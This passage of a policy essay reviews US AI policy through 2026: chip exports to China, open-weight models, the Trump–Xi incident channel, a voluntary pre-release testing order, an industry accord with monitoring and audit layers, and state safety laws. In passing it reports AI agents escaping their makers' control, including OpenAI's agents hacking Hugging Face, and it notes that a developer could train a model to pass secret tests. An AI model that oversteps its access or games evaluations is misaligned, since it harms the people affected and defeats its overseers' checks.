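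Supporters of the race can argue for or against selling chips to China. Huang said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", which fits the plan's first premise. If the largest ecosystem sets the standards, America should want Chinese developers to build on American chips. The China hawks who opposed the sales wanted to deny Chinese labs computing power and keep the American lead. In the race model, the hawks have the stronger argument, because selling capability to the runner-up shrinks the lead that gives the leader time for precautions. Hyams considers the sales proof that the administration doesn't believe its own warnings about China. That goes too far, because the sales also have a commercial rationale, but it is fair to ask why the race rules out 60 days of caution and still allows chip sales.

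For much of 2026, Nvidia delivered few of the licensed chips to China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in one quarter, and announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) said the halt cast doubt on the licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing.

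Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the American approval still stood after the halt. So Nvidia could sell H200s to licensed Chinese customers but was choosing not to, and it had left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast.

The government did close another route to advanced chips. A Chinese company that could not legally buy one could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms. The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

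Renting also complicates one of Hyams's better arguments. He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and says that much of their progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He concludes that "if we slow down, they are likely to slow down." But the estimate counts chips that Chinese companies own, so it would leave out chips they rent. Amodei's waiting period restricts what a company does with a new model internally. If the company still sold access to the model, a Chinese lab could keep training on its outputs during the wait.

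### Open-weight models

The Action Plan's support for open-weight models has a similar problem, because Chinese developers and the Chinese military can use them too. The White House wants American open-weight models to become global standards in business and research, and says they have "geostrategic value". But an American company that publishes a model's weights largely loses any lead the model gave it.

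Safety advocates' main concern is that publishing a model is irreversible. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model running on its own servers can fix it or switch the model off. It can't do either to copies on other people's computers, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. VandeHei and Allen raise this point against Sacks, arguing that the small custom models he wants to spare from regulation include ones that people can download and modify until few guardrails remain.

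The best defence of the plan is that American restraint would not take open-weight models off the internet, because Chinese developers publish them too. In early December 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, still led the open-weight models, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If people are going to download open-weight models, the administration would rather they download American ones.

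The danger added by releasing an American open-weight model depends on how it compares with the models people can already download. A model slightly weaker than the best Chinese one would give attackers little new help, but a clearly stronger one, which the plan hopes for, could give them abilities that no downloadable model had offered before. This is a reason to test the strongest open-weight models before release, while a bad result can still affect whether or how they are released.

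### What Trump and Xi agreed

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects, or agreeing on common aims. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, took a small step in this direction at their Washington summit in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported the same two agreements in *Urgent* (2026).

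The White House called the first of these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that "super intelligence" was Trump's new preferred name for AI in general, so it doesn't show that he now shared the fears about systems far beyond human ability. Xinhua kept calling it AI. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what either country would have to tell the other.

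According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Xi's position with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". Neither leader's words are strong evidence of what his country's developers will do. Xi has an obvious interest in sounding like the more responsible leader, especially if a slower race would help China catch up.

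For the administration, the agreement is compatible with racing China. Trump could talk to Xi about accidents while still saying the main thing was to beat China, and the announced terms don't require any American company to slow down. Safety advocates can see the agreement as a start. Amodei applauded the channel and wants further cooperation, combined with strict export controls. Lifland's plan depends on a much larger commitment, with both countries agreeing to slow down for years.

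Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthroughs but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. A channel for incidents is useful mostly after something has gone wrong. To change how many precautions developers take before an incident, the two governments would have to agree on limits and find a way to check each other's compliance, which Amodei acknowledges is a serious challenge with an authoritarian government.

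## What the government did about testing, state laws and safety research

In spring 2026 the government was worried about Mythos, an unreleased model from the American developer Anthropic. Mythos was so good at finding flaws in software that the company chose not to release it broadly. In a statement for FLI, *White House working group on AI*, Hardin (2026) called Mythos a "wakeup call" and argued that only this choice had prevented havoc on the internet and in the economy. Anthropic had behaved responsibly, as supporters of a voluntary system would hope, but it had made the decision alone, and critics of the Action Plan had objected to leaving such decisions to developers.

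### The June order

The government reacted within weeks. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on testing powerful models before release. Trump also expressed some support for an AI "kill switch", which is close to what FLI had asked for in March 2025. The White House then invited AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. In the signed version, the government asks companies for about a month of access to their models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

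The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, works in four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
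3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Steps 2 to 4 are voluntary for the developer. The order also says that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

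This is more concrete than the Action Plan, which set no time for testing, but it is narrower because the threshold depends only on hacking ability. Under the plan, CAISI was also to help test for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. The June order doesn't mention those risks or CAISI, although the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role. The order doesn't mention the Action Plan either, and Mythos is a likelier reason for its timing than the plan.

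In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called the order "an important step in the right direction" and praised Trump for treating frontier AI as a threat to national security. But he added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and asked for a mandatory review that would let the government block a release. His objection is hard to answer because the developer most likely to refuse a voluntary test may be the one that most needs it.

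The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House finalised it in August. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the terms of cooperation. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell what developers have agreed to or what happens after a bad result.

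### The September accord

By September, the debate had moved from testing to regulation, partly because of reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. In one incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Several AI executives were asking for rules or a slower pace, which made Vice President JD Vance suspicious. "It feels a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse," he told reporters on 14 September, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He didn't say what he thought the companies hoped to gain. He accepted that AI had risks and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, ideally with rules that Congress and the White House both supported.

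Two weeks later, on 29 September, the administration settled for an accord instead of rules. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

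Trump signed an executive order the same day, but it deals with terminology. According to *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026), it directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

The accord has more substance. Edwards describes four layers of controls: monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The monitoring covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and is also meant to stop models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. The accord therefore deals with at least part of the loss-of-control problem, which the Action Plan never mentions.

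The best argument for this approach is speed. The administration got commitments from six companies while Congress was deadlocked, and companies can update their own controls faster than legislators can amend a law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor quoted in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. The accord also leaves open the possibility that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

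Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also argued that the models are so complex that it's "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". If that were true, the outside auditors would be of little use. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. NPR also noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously committed to, some of what they promised.

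The accord originally had no dates. The White House's AI task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. After the task force met with the companies, the White House added dates to the accord on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

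These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see in January whether a company has named an auditor, but outsiders can learn less from them about the audits themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the pledges are still voluntary and that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. Companies are also due to name their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against except each company's existing policy.

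### What became of CAISI

The Action Plan's supporters could point to CAISI as proof that the government would do some testing itself. The office still exists, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director.

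The office has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. This history comes from an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials told the AP anonymously that officials at the office had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, which didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House.

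Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings to please the industry. Others think the office could gain more influence, and perhaps more money, by being closer to the president. Both could be right. Publishing the reports again would address much of the critics' worry, because outsiders could compare the office's findings with what officials and companies said about the same models.

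### Pressure on the states

The Action Plan recommended keeping federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, though it also said the government shouldn't interfere with "prudent" state laws. Safety advocates feared the funding clause was a first step towards blocking state laws altogether. Defenders could reply that it was milder than the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress had considered. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove that moratorium from a budget bill three weeks before the plan came out.

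The administration then went further than the plan. Jones (2026), in *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*, gives FLI's account. Congressional leaders tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill in November 2025. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Among other things, it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Jones thought the order "fairly weak" without Congress behind it. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state AI regulation.

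So the advocates were largely right in their fears about what the administration would attempt. But the plan may not have caused these attempts, since the campaign for preemption was under way before the plan came out.

The case for a single national standard is that AI companies sell the same model in every state. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the December order was meant to protect them from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Complying with fifty different sets of rules could be expensive, especially for small companies, and the largest states could end up setting policy for the others.

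This argument is weaker for laws about catastrophic risk, because few states have them and the two best known are similar. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same training threshold as Biden's order, 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Large developers above that threshold must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The act also protects certain employee whistleblowers, and the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that complies with one law would already have done much of the work to comply with the other.

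An executive order can't overturn either law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and at the end of September 2026 Duball still described Congress as at an impasse. Duball also relays a report that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face hack cited California's act to argue that OpenAI couldn't excuse itself by saying its AI had acted autonomously.

The strongest reason to keep the state laws is that the federal government has offered no binding rules to replace them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce as the framework's topics, but not catastrophic risk. According to Duball, Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI safety.

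Safety advocates don't necessarily object to national rules. In the statement that Jones introduces, Michael Kleinman of FLI attacked "federal preemption without meaningful guardrails". FLI has also welcomed a federal bill proposed by Senator Marsha Blackburn. A national law at least as strict as California's might satisfy many people on both sides, although it would stop states from trying something stricter.

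The state laws have limits too. They require developers to disclose risks, but not to get permission before releasing a model. Most of the newer state efforts that Duball describes are about chatbots and automated decisions, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Money for research and biosecurity

Many reviewers of the Action Plan liked its research and biosecurity measures but doubted that they would be funded. CAISI does get some money, $10 million a year according to ABC News, which is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That is enough to keep a small office going, but not much for one with so many tasks under the plan. OpenAI, whose models the office tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

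It is less clear what happened to DARPA's programme on interpretability and control, or to the enforceable rule on DNA screening. The June 2026 order mentions neither. Its provision closest to research funding requires the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes have money for AI that detects software vulnerabilities. The agencies may still have acted, since DARPA could pay for a programme out of its existing budget and research funders could add a screening condition to their grants. The Wilson Center could not verify about a third of the plan's recommendations from public records, so outsiders often can't tell whether a measure was abandoned or carried out without publicity.

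Meanwhile, the military has gone ahead with the use of AI that the research was meant to make safe. According to the White House, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. If these systems are still as unpredictable as the plan described, the research is more urgent now than when the plan recommended it.

### The unreleased model in December 2026

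The table below returns to the example of an American developer with an unreleased model that could seriously help someone seeking a biological weapon. It compares the developer's position under the July 2025 plan with its position in December 2026, if the company is large enough for California's act to apply in full.

| Question | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have to assess the danger? | No | Yes, under California's act. The six signatories of the accord have also promised to monitor for it |
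| Can federal experts test the model first? | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| Does it have to disclose what it found? | No | It has to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the model |
| Can employees safely warn officials? | The plan gives them no protection | California's act protects staff who work on these risks |
| Can the federal government block the release? | The plan gives no agency that power | The June order and the accord give no agency that power |

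The developer now has more to do, and most of the requirements come from California. The June order may not help much, because a model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold. CAISI could still test it by agreement with the developer, though the public might never see the result.

If the developer signed the accord, its internal team and outside auditor might catch the problem once they are in place. They would report to a committee of the company's own board, which is supposed to make sure the problem is fixed. That gives a worried safety team a better chance of being heard. But the accord contains no penalty if the board releases the model anyway, and California's act would mainly ensure that the public could read about the risk on the day of its release.
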